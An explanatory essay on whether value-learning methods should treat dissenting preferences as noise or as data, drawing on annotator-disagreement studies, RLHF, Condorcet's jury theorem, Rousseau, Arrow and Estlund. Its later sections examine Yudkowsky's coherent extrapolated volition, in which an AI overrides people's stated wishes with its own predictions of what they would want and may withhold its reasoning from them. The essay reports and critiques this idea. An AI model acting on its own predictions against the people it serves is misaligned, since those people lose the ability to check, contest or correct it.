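# How value-learning procedures treat people who disagree: dissenting preferences as noise or as data

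## What does it mean to treat a dissenting preference as noise or as data?

Value learning is AI research that tries to work out what people want from what they say and choose, so that an AI system can act on it. A stated preference is what a person says or chooses in answer to a question. A procedure may also produce an inferred preference, which is something the person wants or would want whether or not they have said so, and it may combine many people's preferences into a single collective view for the whole group. Usually somebody's stated preference conflicts with that view. The procedure's designers can treat this dissenting preference as noise, meaning variation that carries no information about what they are trying to learn, and average it out or delete it. They can instead treat it as data, in which case deleting it would lose information and change what they learn.

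Suppose the makers of a home-care AI that reminds older people to take their medicine and keeps them company ask 100 people whether it may tell a patient's family that the patient is drinking. Seventy say yes and thirty say no. The worry behind a no is real. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) reports what residents, relatives and caregivers want from care robots, and one resident trusted that anything they told the robot would stay confidential.

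There are at least four ways to explain the thirty. Some people may have tapped the wrong button or stopped reading halfway through. Some may have a fact wrong, such as believing that the patient's medicine is harmless with alcohol when it is not. Others may have taken "may tell" to mean "may tell without warning the patient first" and answered no, even though they would accept a call to the daughter after a warning. And some may know the facts, read the question as the makers meant it, and believe that what an adult drinks at home is nobody else's business.

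Researchers who study labelling have drawn up similar lists. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), on the labelling of toxic online comments, has four headings: differences between the raters, problems with the comment, unclear task descriptions and "true" randomness. It has no separate heading for factual mistakes, perhaps because whether a comment is toxic seldom depends on a fact. "Read it differently" can also cover both mistakes and legitimate disagreement. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, count misunderstanding the instructions as an error, along with sloppiness and trouble with the interface, but they count disagreement over an ambiguous task as legitimate. By that test, a person who took one of two fair readings of "may tell" did not make a mistake, as they would have by misreading a clear question.

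You can't tell from a count of 70 yes's and 30 no's which explanation holds. Suppose some of the hundred people never read the question and tapped a button at random, so that about half of them landed on each answer. If 20 people did this, ten of the no's and ten of the yes's are random, which leaves 20 considered no's and 60 considered yes's. If 60 people did it, all 30 no's could be random, in which case everyone who read the question said yes. If nobody did it, all 30 people who said no meant it. Deleting the minority is also a poor way to remove careless answers, because in the case with 20 random tappers it removes 20 considered no's along with the ten random ones, and leaves the ten random yes's in place.

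Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report a purer form of the same difficulty in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of what voting theory can contribute to AI training. If each person makes only one comparison between two options, an indifferent population produces the same even split as a population of two camps with strong and opposite views. Two comparisons per person are enough to tell these cases apart, under fairly mild assumptions about how preferences are structured.

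*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined why annotators, the people who judge an AI system's outputs, disagreed in two collections of their judgments. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs of replies, and they diverged over which was better in about 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each of 12,000 pairs, and 24% diverged. A disagreement could have several causes at once. Differing tastes in length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Underspecified requests contributed to 20% and 22%, respectively. For example, when a request asked the system to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program, one reply described itself as a server and the other behaved like one. Mistakes in the replies, which some annotators miss or mind less than others do, contributed to 14%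 and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the divergence comes from individual tastes and not from annotators' errors. I would give that conclusion some weight, though three of the researchers assigned the causes by reading samples, without asking the annotators, and they agreed with one another only moderately.

The annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments, reviewed their own disagreements. Before the review, they had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on what they were labelling. After they corrected their errors and counted different answers as agreement when they accepted them as equally correct, the figure was at least 72% for everything they labelled. Cases that fit none of the milder categories, usually because one annotator fundamentally rejected another's interpretation, made up 0% to 9%. Much of the apparent conflict in the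 raw labels therefore came from errors or from answers that were equally acceptable. The proportions from either project may not carry over to a question like the one about drinking, where answers probably depend more on values.

### Five things to do with the thirty

Whatever lies behind the no's, the makers of the care AI have to do something with them.

| Treatment | What happens to the thirty no's | Noise or data? |
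| --- | --- | --- |
| Discard | The makers record "yes" as the answer and drop the rest | Noise |
| Correct | The makers replace each no with what they think the person would say without the mistake | The answer is noise; the person's aims are data |
| Average in | The no's lower the score for telling the family from 1.0 to 0.7 | Data for the score, but often read as noise around a true value |
| Represent separately | The makers keep both answers on record, or let each patient choose a setting | Data |
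| Let them block | The system stays silent unless the thirty come round | Data |

Discarding dissenting answers is common in labelling. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes the "majority wins" version, in which researchers treat the most common label as the truth and throw the others away. Another version excludes the disputed item altogether, which discards the majority's answers too.

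Correction is harder to classify. Suppose a woman said no because she mistakenly thought the medicine was safe with alcohol, and the makers change her answer to yes. They have discarded her answer, but they did so because they believe she wants the patient to come to no harm, and they need to be right about that. They could also tell her that the medicine is unsafe with alcohol and ask again, which leaves the correction to her.

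Averaging uses every answer, but on this question it may have the same result as discarding the thirty no's. If the system does whatever scores above one half, it phones the daughter whether the score is 0.7 or 1.0. The no's can change the outcome once there is a rival option. If "tell the doctor" scores 0.8, it beats a phone call that scores 0.7 but would lose to one that scores 1.0. The 0.7 can represent either a divided public or a hundred people's imperfect judgments of a single true answer. Halpern and colleagues find the second reading built into the usual methods of training from human feedback, which treat conflicting preferences as "noisy observations of a common ground truth".

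The makers can represent the thirty separately and still decide the matter. Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority vote and formally record the dissenting opinions beside it. Blocking goes further by giving the dissenters control of the outcome. It favours whatever happens when people don't agree, which in this case is that the system stays silent. If the system already reported to families, and the survey asked whether it should stop, the people who wanted the reports to continue would hold the veto.

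### Three questions in one phrase

"Noise or data" runs together three questions, and a person can answer them differently for the same thirty no's.

One question is whether the answer reflects a real preference, since behaviour depends on circumstances as well as on what a person wants. The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* illustrates this with two academics who review papers for a conference. One writes 800 words per review and the other 400, so a naive system would conclude that the first is more thorough. But the first is a senior professor with little teaching, and the second is a postdoc who works 60-hour weeks and writes reviews at midnight. In the care survey, someone might answer "no" because "yes" leads to six follow-up questions. Researchers can test for this, for example by asking the same person the same question some weeks later.

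It also matters whether the question has one correct answer for everyone. Kraus and Kroll define noise as unwanted variation that obscures the "true label" of an item, which only works if the item has one. They place labelling tasks on a scale that starts with tasks like counting how often the name Susan occurs in a document, where a deviating answer is probably wrong. In the middle are tasks with clear guidelines and some real ambiguity, such as saying what a blurry image shows. At the far end are tasks like identifying sexist language, which require people to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Kraus and Kroll want to keep the disagreement on these tasks, though not all of it, because people get tired and make slips on subjective questions too.

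High agreement does not prove that a shared fact exists. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who set out to classify violence on television and wrote rules strict enough to make their coders agree. The coders agreed to put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The question about the drinking patient belongs at several places on the scale because only part of it is clearly factual. Chemistry can settle whether the medicine reacts with alcohol, but it can't settle whether a daughter's wish to know outweighs her father's privacy, which probably isn't a matter of fact.

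Even if all thirty no's are sincere, well informed and about values, the makers still have to decide how much weight to give them. The Stanford course borrows a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen between preferences about one's own life and "nosy" preferences about other people's choices. A patient who says no is talking partly about his own life, while most of the other respondents are talking about somebody else's, whichever way they answer, so one could argue for counting the patient more. One could also argue for one person, one vote, in which case the thirty lose. Outvoting them is still different from treating their answers as noise, because election officials count and publish the losing votes too.

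### Three ways to infer a collective view, and one way to ask

Extrapolation means working out what a person would want with more knowledge, more thought or better self-knowledge. The best-known proposal is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). He imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, although he asked for box A. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends this idea to humanity. A very advanced AI would act on the wishes that people would share if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. This differs from a majority vote, because a weak and self-contradictory preference of 60% of people might give way to a strong and clear preference of 10%. Yudkowsky also wants it to be easier to counter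 agreement than to create it. In the care survey, CEV would replace the hundred answers with predictions of what the same hundred people would say after much more learning and thought.

Hypothetical consent is agreement that a person has not given but would give under specified conditions. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) builds on contractualism, the view in moral and political philosophy that people with different values can find out what to do by asking what they would agree to in a fair negotiation. Ideally everyone affected would meet and bargain, but that is rarely practical, so an AI system could simulate the bargain with models of the parties or apply a rule from an earlier bargain. In one mathematical version, the best arrangement is the one with the largest product of everyone's gains, each measured against what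 that person would have without an agreement. An arrangement that leaves one party with no gain therefore scores zero, however well the others do. For the care AI, simulated versions of the patient, the daughter and the nurse might agree to a call to the family after a fall but not after a glass of wine.

The aggregation of human feedback is the family already in wide use. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, starts out as a program that continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model at this stage continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then moving on to the governor of Florida and federal funds for faith-based organisations. Developers turn such a program into an assistant in three steps. First, they train it on examples of questions with good answers. Second,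 they show annotators a prompt with two possible replies, ask which is better, and use the choices to fit a reward model, a second program that gives any reply a numerical score. They usually fit it using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer one reply to another depends only on the gap between the two scores. Third, the language model writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. This last step is reinforcement learning, and the whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

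For the care question, a hundred annotators might compare a reply that offers to call the daughter with one that promises to keep quiet, and seventy might choose the call. As Zhang and colleagues note, developers commonly reduce such votes to the majority's choice before they fit the reward model, though they can also include every vote as a separate example. Either way, a standard reward model gives each reply a single score, and the language model learns only from those scores. RLHF is now one of several stages of training, and Lambert describes newer methods for tasks whose answers a program can check. But people still do some of the choosing. In the July 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' jobs.

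Deliberative polling reports answers that people have actually given, and infers nothing of this kind. According to Stanford's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the organisers poll a random, representative sample, send the participants balanced briefing materials and invite them to spend a weekend discussing the issue. Fishkin and Luskin explain in *The Academic debate* that trained moderators lead small groups, and that competing experts and politicians appear in sessions for the whole gathering. Afterwards the organisers survey the sample again. On the care question, the hundred would read about alcohol and medicine, hear the case for the daughter and the case for the patient, and argue over what "may tell" covers. They might end up at 85 to 15, at 55 to 45, or back at 70 to 30 with different people on each side.

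## Is being outvoted evidence of being wrong?

Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762) makes the classic case for treating a minority as mistaken. In book IV, chapter 2 (*Voting* in the Standard Ebooks edition), he asks how a citizen can be free while obeying a law he voted against. He answers that an assembly voting on a law asks its members whether the law conforms to the general will, not whether they approve of it. The general will is roughly what the citizens want as citizens, for the common good, rather than what each wants for himself. Each vote is an opinion on that point, so if the other side wins, "this proves neither more nor less than that I was mistaken". Rousseau adds that the loser should even be glad, because by winning he would have got the opposite of what he really willed.

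On this view, the thirty people who said no to telling the family about the patient's drinking were guessing what the whole group wills, not expressing a wish. Being outvoted shows that they guessed wrong.

Rousseau added the condition that the majority must still have the qualities of the general will. He knew that agreement can have bad causes, and described Roman senators who voted by acclamation out of fear and flattery. He wanted serious questions to require near-unanimity, though he accepted a majority of one when a decision could not wait. The chapter gives no reason to think that the majority is more likely to be right, but the mathematician Condorcet supplied one in 1785.

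### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, exactly one of which is correct, and that every voter has the same probability *p*, greater than one half, of choosing the correct one. Suppose also that the voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. Condorcet's jury theorem is that, under these assumptions, the probability of a correct majority rises with the number of voters (counting odd numbers only, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. If *p* is 0.6, one voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of nine voters is right 73% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. This happens because the share of correct votes settles near 0.6, which is more than half, as the number of voters grows.

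Someone who has just lost a vote wants to know how likely this majority is to be right, given the count, rather than how often majorities are right in general. Suppose 101 voters, each with an independent 0.6 chance of being right, split 60 to 41. If the majority is right, 60 people were right and 41 were wrong, and the probability of those votes is 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴¹. If the minority is right, the probability is 0.4⁶⁰ × 0.6⁴¹. The ratio of the first to the second is (0.6/0.4)⁶⁰⁻⁴¹, or 1.5¹⁹, which is about 2,200. If the two answers seemed equally likely before the vote, the odds are now about 2,200 to 1 that the majority is right.

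If 101 voters each have an independent 60% chance of being right, about 40 of them will be wrong, so 41 dissenters are to be expected. The odds that the majority is right depend only on its margin. They are about 2,200 to 1 for a vote of 60 to 41, and the same for 19 to 0 or 510 to 491. With a margin of one, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, so the fifty losers in a 51–50 vote have only weak evidence that they are wrong, though Rousseau would have called it proof.

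A dissenter might reply that she knows more than the others. In the 60–41 vote, the other hundred people voted 60 to 40 against her, which puts the odds against her at about 3,300 to 1 before she counts her own opinion. Her expertise alone would justify holding out only if she were wrong on fewer than one in 3,300 such questions. Expertise counts for more in small groups. The political scientist Bernard Grofman and the sociologist Scott Feld give an example in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (1989), an exchange with the philosophers Estlund and Waldron. In a group of nine, three members are each right 90% of the time and the other six are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 91% of the time. The best rule is right 97% of the time. It weights each vote by the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is how often the voter is right, so each expert's vote gets 2.20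 and each of the others gets 0.41. Under that rule, if the experts split two to one, the other six can overturn the expert majority only by voting unanimously against it.

### Breaking the assumptions

If each voter is right with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6, the odds reverse, and it is 2,200 to 1 that the *minority* is right. Condorcet expected that voters could do worse than chance. Waldron quotes him blaming prejudice and warning that a large assembly will often "combine great ignorance with many prejudices", so that adding members makes a false decision more likely. In the care survey, a widespread false belief that the patient's medicine is harmless with alcohol could make respondents more likely to be wrong than right.

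You cannot tell from the count which case applies, because voters who are right 60% of the time and voters who are right 40% of the time are equally likely to split 60 to 41. If you think there is an 80% chance that voters are right 60% of the time on this question and a 20% chance that they are right 40% of the time, your odds that the majority is right should be about 4 to 1. Polling a million more people would barely change those odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a version of the theorem in which voters' competence depends on circumstances such as the quality of the evidence they share. As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

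Shared evidence also undermines independence. A secret ballot stops people from copying one another's votes, but they may still have read the same newspaper. Suppose the 101 voters took their answers from eleven newspapers, each right with probability 0.6. Six papers, read by 60 of the voters, backed yes, and five, read by the other 41, backed no. There are then only eleven independent opinions, with a margin of one, so the odds that the majority is right fall from 2,200:1 to 1.5:1. Weaker dependence also matters. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of independent answers as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of people and *r* is the correlation between any two of their answers. If the correlation is only 0.1, 101 people give about nine independent answers, and no number of people can give more than ten. Rousseau makes a similar point in an earlier chapter, *Whether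 the General Will Is Fallible*, where he complains that once factions form there are only as many votes as factions.

In the 1989 exchange, the philosopher David Estlund argues that the harm comes from deference, not from talking before a vote. A man who votes yes because his neighbour does adds no information, but one whose neighbour persuades him with a good argument may be more likely to be right than before.

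If there is no common fact for the voters to be right about, you can still work out 1.5¹⁹, but "right with probability 0.6" no longer means anything. There may be no such fact in matters of taste, and philosophers disagree about whether there is one in moral questions. The theorem doesn't need moral facts that hold for everyone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, a standard that a society had settled on before the vote would be enough.

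Rousseau may fail even that requirement. Grofman and Feld (1988), in *Rousseau's General Will*, read him as an informal Condorcet who held that there is a common good, that citizens sometimes misjudge it, and that a vote among citizens trying to identify it is the most reliable guide to what it is. Wyckoff (2011), in *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, objects that for Rousseau the majority's opinion *is* the general will, not merely good evidence of it. The theorem then cannot support him, because there is nothing independent for the majority to be right about. But Rousseau's condition about the qualities of the majority implies that a majority can miss the general will, which fits Wyckoff's reading badly. If the majority can't be wrong, the loser is mistaken by definition and learns nothing about the merits of the law from being outvoted. If it can be wrong, Rousseau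 needs evidence that the voters are competent and independent.

Voters may also be answering different questions. Estlund notes that Rousseau's factional voter is asked what benefits the state but answers with what benefits his party. In the care survey, a patient might answer with what is best for patients and a daughter with what is best for families, and both could be right. Counting their votes together would not pool knowledge about any single question. If everyone votes for what suits them, a majority can be good evidence of what suits most people, but an outvoted patient has not made a mistake about what suits him.

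### Two readings of the same ballots

Voting theorists have worked with two views of what a vote is, both described by Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*. On the first view, people's preferences are their own, there is no point in modelling where they came from, and the purpose of voting is to find the compromise that serves the voters best overall. On the second, some options are better than others whatever anyone prefers, and votes are noisy estimates of how good the options are. Whoever counts the votes should then choose the answer that makes the observed votes most probable, called the maximum-likelihood estimate.

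Condorcet started the tradition of treating votes as noisy estimates of a correct ranking. He supposed that voters rank any two options correctly with a fixed probability above one half, and he worked out which ranking is most likely to be correct when there are two or three options. Two centuries later, H. Peyton Young solved the problem for any number of options. His answer matched a rule that John Kemeny had already proposed, which is to choose the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the voters' pairwise preferences.

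Conitzer and Sandholm ask whether familiar voting rules are maximum-likelihood estimates under some pattern of independent voter errors. They show that the Borda rule is. With three options, this rule gives two points to a voter's first choice, one to their second and none to their last. If voters place the truly best option first with probability 4/7, second with probability 2/7 and last with probability 1/7, each extra point doubles the likelihood that an option is the best. The option with the most points is therefore the maximum-likelihood estimate. A similar construction works for every rule that awards points by position, including ordinary plurality voting.

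No pattern of independent errors among voters can justify the Bucklin rule as a way to find the correct option. The rule counts first choices, then first and second choices together, and so on until some option has a majority. Conitzer and Sandholm construct two groups of voters that each elect option *a* separately but elect *b* when they vote together. If voters' errors were independent and each group's ballots were evidence for *a*, the combined ballots would also be evidence for *a*.

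A person's choice of voting rule doesn't show whether they regard the losing votes as errors or as real preferences. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) restates a theorem that a rule maximises the voters' total utility, for some way of assigning utilities, if and only if it is a maximum-likelihood estimator for some pattern of noise. One person can therefore treat the Borda winner as the most probable truth while another treats the same winner as the best compromise. Developers who fit reward models usually treat disagreement as noise, according to Halpern and colleagues.

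The economist Kenneth Arrow is the central figure in the tradition that treats votes as preferences to reconcile. Condorcet had found the difficulty that Arrow generalised. Suppose that the care AI can tell the daughter, tell the doctor or stay silent, and that three equal groups rank the options like this:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Daughter | Doctor | Silence |
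| B | Doctor | Silence | Daughter |
| C | Silence | Daughter | Doctor |

Two thirds of the voters prefer the daughter to the doctor, two thirds prefer the doctor to silence, and two thirds prefer silence to the daughter. Each group loses one of these contests by two to one. If losing proved that a group was mistaken, all three majorities would have to be right, but no ranking agrees with all of them. So if there is a correct ranking, at least one losing group is right about the comparison it lost. A statistician in Condorcet's tradition would attribute the cycle to chance errors and still look for the most probable ranking. Someone who treats the votes as preferences would conclude that nobody has made an error and that majority voting has produced no coherent collective view.

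Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two options only by how people rank those two, and giving nobody dictatorial power. Treating votes as judgments about the common good may not avoid this problem. Estlund argues that if the common good is a function of how each option ranks in each person's interests, Arrow's theorem applies to the common good before anyone votes.

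### Losing a vote without changing one's mind

Epistemic democrats hold that voting can find correct answers to political questions. In the philosopher Joshua Cohen's 1986 account, a standard of correctness exists independently of the vote, votes express beliefs about what meets that standard, and citizens adjust their beliefs partly in light of what others believe. Being outvoted therefore gives a dissenter a reason to reconsider, though not necessarily to give in. Grofman and Feld trust the majority more, but not on every question. They say that a search for the general will presupposes some shared basic values, and they deny that every choice has a public interest to discover.

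Estlund is an epistemic democrat too, but he denies that the minority must defer. In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* (1997) he defends "epistemic proceduralism", the view that a decision is legitimate because it came from a fair procedure that tends to do better than chance, on grounds that all reasonable citizens can accept. A legitimate decision can still be wrong. According to reading notes on the essay at adambrown.info, Estlund breaks with Rousseau by holding that agreeing to a vote should not oblige a voter to give up her moral judgment of the result. She can obey the law while still saying it is a mistake.

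That seems right about obedience, but the question of belief is harder. If a voter accepts that 101 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, and that she is no better than they are, she should become less confident when she loses by 60 to 41. Estlund avoids this conclusion because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he rejects Condorcet's competence assumption and calls the theorem "too shaky a basis". If a procedure is right only 60% of the time, its verdict gives odds of 1.5 to 1, and a dissenter's own good reasons could easily outweigh that.

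Estlund's position leaves him with less to say in favour of the procedure. Gerald Gaus complained that he had offered little defence of the claim that democracies tend to decide well, and Estlund (2011) agreed in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*. Another critic, in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, thinks that even Estlund's version emphasises correctness so much that it cannot explain why diverse views might be productive. Still, Estlund has separated accepting a decision from believing it. Yudkowsky also denies that a dissenter must defer, in his case to an extrapolated collective view that nobody has voted on.

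## How does coherent extrapolated volition treat people who disagree with it?

Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI acts on its predictions of what people would want, not on their votes. A person might object because the AI predicts that she would want something other than what she is asking for. Yudkowsky mostly treats this conflict as a mistake on her part. She might also object because the AI has predicted her wishes correctly but other people's have prevailed. He treats this as a real disagreement between people's extrapolated wishes, which the AI has to weigh.

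### Overruling people with their own wishes

Fred makes the simplest kind of mistake when he asks for box A but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky lists several things a helper could do, such as advise Fred to ask for box B, let him look inside both, hand him box B, move the diamond into box A, or let him choose badly so that he learns to take more care. Yudkowsky rejects the reply that there is no problem because Fred asked for box A and got it.

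The woman in the care survey who said no because she thought the patient's medicine was safe with alcohol is in Fred's position. If she would say yes once she knew the danger, CEV counts her as a yes. Extrapolation can also create dissenters, because some of the seventy who said yes might say no if they learned, for example, that patients stop confiding in a system that reports on them.

The AI can also overrule a choice that involves no factual mistake. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but rationalises the decision by saying that Steve has to be stopped from hurting people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of what Fred would want. The AI therefore follows Fred's value about killing over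 his desire to kill Steve.

Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how far to trust such a prediction, and calls them ad hoc.

| Measure | What it means | A respondent in the care survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread | The AI can't predict what the person would want | She could end up on either side, depending on whom she talked to |
| Muddle | The person's wishes contradict each other | He would resent a call to the family, and would also resent it if nobody called |
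| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now | She would agree at once on hearing that the medicine is dangerous with alcohol |

The woman's case is an example of a short distance. At a medium distance, the person would need long education and argument before the wish looked obvious. Yudkowsky places Fred's wish not to kill Steve at this distance. At a long distance, the person would find the wish incomprehensible.

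Muddle matters most for a dissenter who won't listen. Suppose Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls his wishes muddled, and muddled wishes count for less. The indignation makes them muddled. If Fred simply liked box A and wouldn't mind finding it empty, his wishes would not be muddled, however stubborn he was. Similarly, a respondent who refuses to read about alcohol and medicine has given a muddled no if she would be furious with the makers when the patient died, but a clear no if she would stand by her answer even after a death.

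Yudkowsky wants a stricter rule for people who try to help one another. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his answer, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's wishes while Fred protests. He thinks people are too bad at predicting what others would want, and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. He allows exceptions, such as parents and children, and he doesn't apply the rule to a vastly more capable AI, which he compares to a genie. If a genie explained why a wish was deadly and then granted it because Fred told it to stop talking back, Yudkowsky would see little moral difference between that and shooting Fred.

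This exemption depends on the AI predicting well, and the person it overrules may have no way to check. If the extrapolation covers a short distance, someone could explain the facts to Fred and see whether he agrees, but he couldn't follow the explanation of a long one. Yudkowsky also guesses that a CEV would harm people by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. Fred's agreement would then remain a prediction even where it would be easy to ask him, and he would protest in the same way whether the prediction was right or wrong. His present choice would still count for something in the extrapolation. Yudkowsky expects people's choices to converge with what they would want as they grow wiser, until they can vote directly.

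### Weighing extrapolated people against each other

Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to remove much disagreement, because some of it comes from factual errors, poor reasoning and impulses that people would rather not have. He also thinks that hatreds tend to cancel out, since Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things. The wishes of people who love everyone, in his view, add up. Whether fully informed people would agree is contested, and the AI needs a way to handle any remaining disagreement.

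Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, where those wishes are predictable and consistent and meet no strong opposition. Supporters add to coherence, especially if they feel strongly or have a settled philosophy, and opponents subtract from it, though less if their opposition is muddled. As a result, 10% of people with firm wishes might counter 60% with muddled ones.

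The rules also favour objections over requests. It should take less agreement to stop the AI from acting than to make it act, whether the action would cause something or prevent it. The AI should also need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. Distance and spread weaken a request for action faster than they weaken a warning. Yudkowsky imagines that humanity's far-future selves will probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons nobody alive can follow. He doesn't think this would justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but he thinks it probably would justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

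Suppose the AI extrapolates the volition of the hundred people in the care survey. Sixty mildly want it to tell families about a patient's drinking, but would resent it if it reported on them. Ten firmly and consistently want it to keep quiet, and the other thirty don't mind. Yudkowsky gives no formula, so the numbers here are only illustrative. If a mild wish counts as 1, a firm wish counts as 5, and muddle (here, the supporters' inconsistency) halves a wish's weight, then the supporters have 30 points and the opponents have 50. The AI keeps quiet, even without extra weight for blocking. If a firm wish counts as only 2, the opponents have 20 points, and they win only if blocking multiplies their weight by more than 1.5. The result depends on how the AI compares the strength of different people's feelings, which Yudkowsky leaves open.

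If the extrapolation is too chaotic, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the question pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely. Where the future depends on decisions people have not yet made, it should keep their options open. He accepts that the AI might find nothing that humanity can be said to want.

Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky says that he had confused the process that the programmers start, which should find out what people want to run in its place, with the arrangements that people might like to live under. He now regards the rules about coherence as optional arrangements for people to live under, which could appear in the starting process only if they did not make it too hard to replace. He worries that people who have to compromise on everything can hardly ever agree to stop compromising, so a sufficiently strong win might have to rewrite the whole process.

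The ten firm objectors in the care survey would lose their guarantee, because the hundred would first settle how to decide such questions, and a large enough majority could choose a rule that gave firm objections no extra weight. Yudkowsky made the 60% and 10% rule optional, so it does not guarantee protection for minorities under CEV.

### What if most people turn out to be selfish?

Yudkowsky considers what could happen if only 20% of people cared about kindness after extrapolation. The other 80% might allow anyone with enough computing power to create conscious beings and torture them, since the 80% would lose nothing by it. They might take away the votes of the 20%, or make sure the 20% grew up selfish too. He calls this "a real possibility" and declines to program against it.

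Christian Rovner, a correspondent of Yudkowsky's, was uncomfortable with this and told him so. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about inalienable rights only from people who believe in them, so if most extrapolated people don't, that majority may win. He said that writing a bill of rights into the starting process would amount to the programmers taking over the world. He guessed that extrapolated humanity would add such a bill for itself, but said that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

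By that estimate, he might get as many as seven right, and a minority could need them. He would answer that people can add a missing right later but may never be able to remove a bad one. But the majority has to want to add the missing right, and Rovner is worried about the case in which it doesn't.

Yudkowsky defends his collective starting point in a similar way. An AI could instead give each individual their own extrapolated wish. He objects that a collective process could later choose to become an individual one, but an individual process could never become collective, because nobody in it could change the rules for how individuals affect one another. Any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent. His example is a six-month-old whose extrapolated wish, taken alone, might not include growing into a human adult. Most adults would want to rescue the child from that.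 He concedes that if libertarians are right, he is wrong to allow even the possibility of coercion, but he is uncertain and prefers the choice that humanity could reverse. However, not all of humanity could reverse it, because people whom the first majority disenfranchised would have no say.

He does object to building disenfranchisement into the design. When another correspondent suggested relying on the vision of a few unusually wise people, he answered that the AI should extrapolate everyone towards wisdom, and that he strongly disliked giving wiser people more weight.

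The remaining safeguard against a terrible outcome is the "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and decide only whether to go ahead or stop. Yudkowsky is unsure whether a finished theory would need one. He worries about letting the past veto the future, since even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have been disgusted to see interracial marriage in the America of 2000. But he thinks the programmers may also stop the process at any point before it becomes irrevocable, though they may not steer it.

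The judge's off switch gives the minority no vote, and it protects them only if the judge is horrified on their behalf. It can only stop everything at once, so a judge who found one grave injustice in an otherwise splendid future could not remove it and keep the rest. After a refusal, the programmers could try another definition of what people want, though Yudkowsky would allow them only about three attempts.

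When asked what happens if someone disagrees with the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky first says that arguing with your own extrapolated wishes would be silly and harmful, because you would be inventing reasons against a good answer. But he adds that he might disagree himself because his own extrapolated wish could differ from humanity's, the extrapolation could be wrong, or a different starting process might have worked out differently. He says a CEV would have "no moral authority", and he would not be under "the slightest obligation" to change his opinions to match it.

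Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a dissenter may go on thinking that the collective view is wrong, although the AI will act on it anyway. Rousseau's outvoted citizen, by contrast, has to conclude that he was mistaken about the general will. Unlike the citizen, the dissenter also can't tell whether she is arguing with other people or with a better-informed version of herself if the AI doesn't show its reasoning.

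### Acting only where wishes cohere

Yudkowsky's later account of CEV, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, is on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. It describes an AI that would do what most existing people would predictably want after extrapolation, and would leave alone the matters on which their wishes fail to cohere. Nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but it should not interfere with pizza toppings, because people would probably go on disagreeing about them.

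The AI would consider how strongly people hold their preferences as well as how many people hold them. If most people cared little about animals even after extrapolation, a small group that strongly opposed cruelty should be able to prevent it. A vegan would therefore not need to seize control of the AI to protect animals. She would have to use some of her influence on this question, though, which would leave her less for others.

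If an AI acts only where people's wishes cohere, a minority's dissent can keep the AI from acting against them, but it may not protect them from other people. Suppose 80% of people want to seize the land of the other 20% and are strong enough to do it. The AI finds no shared wish to help with the seizure or to stop it. If it therefore does nothing, the 20% lose their land.

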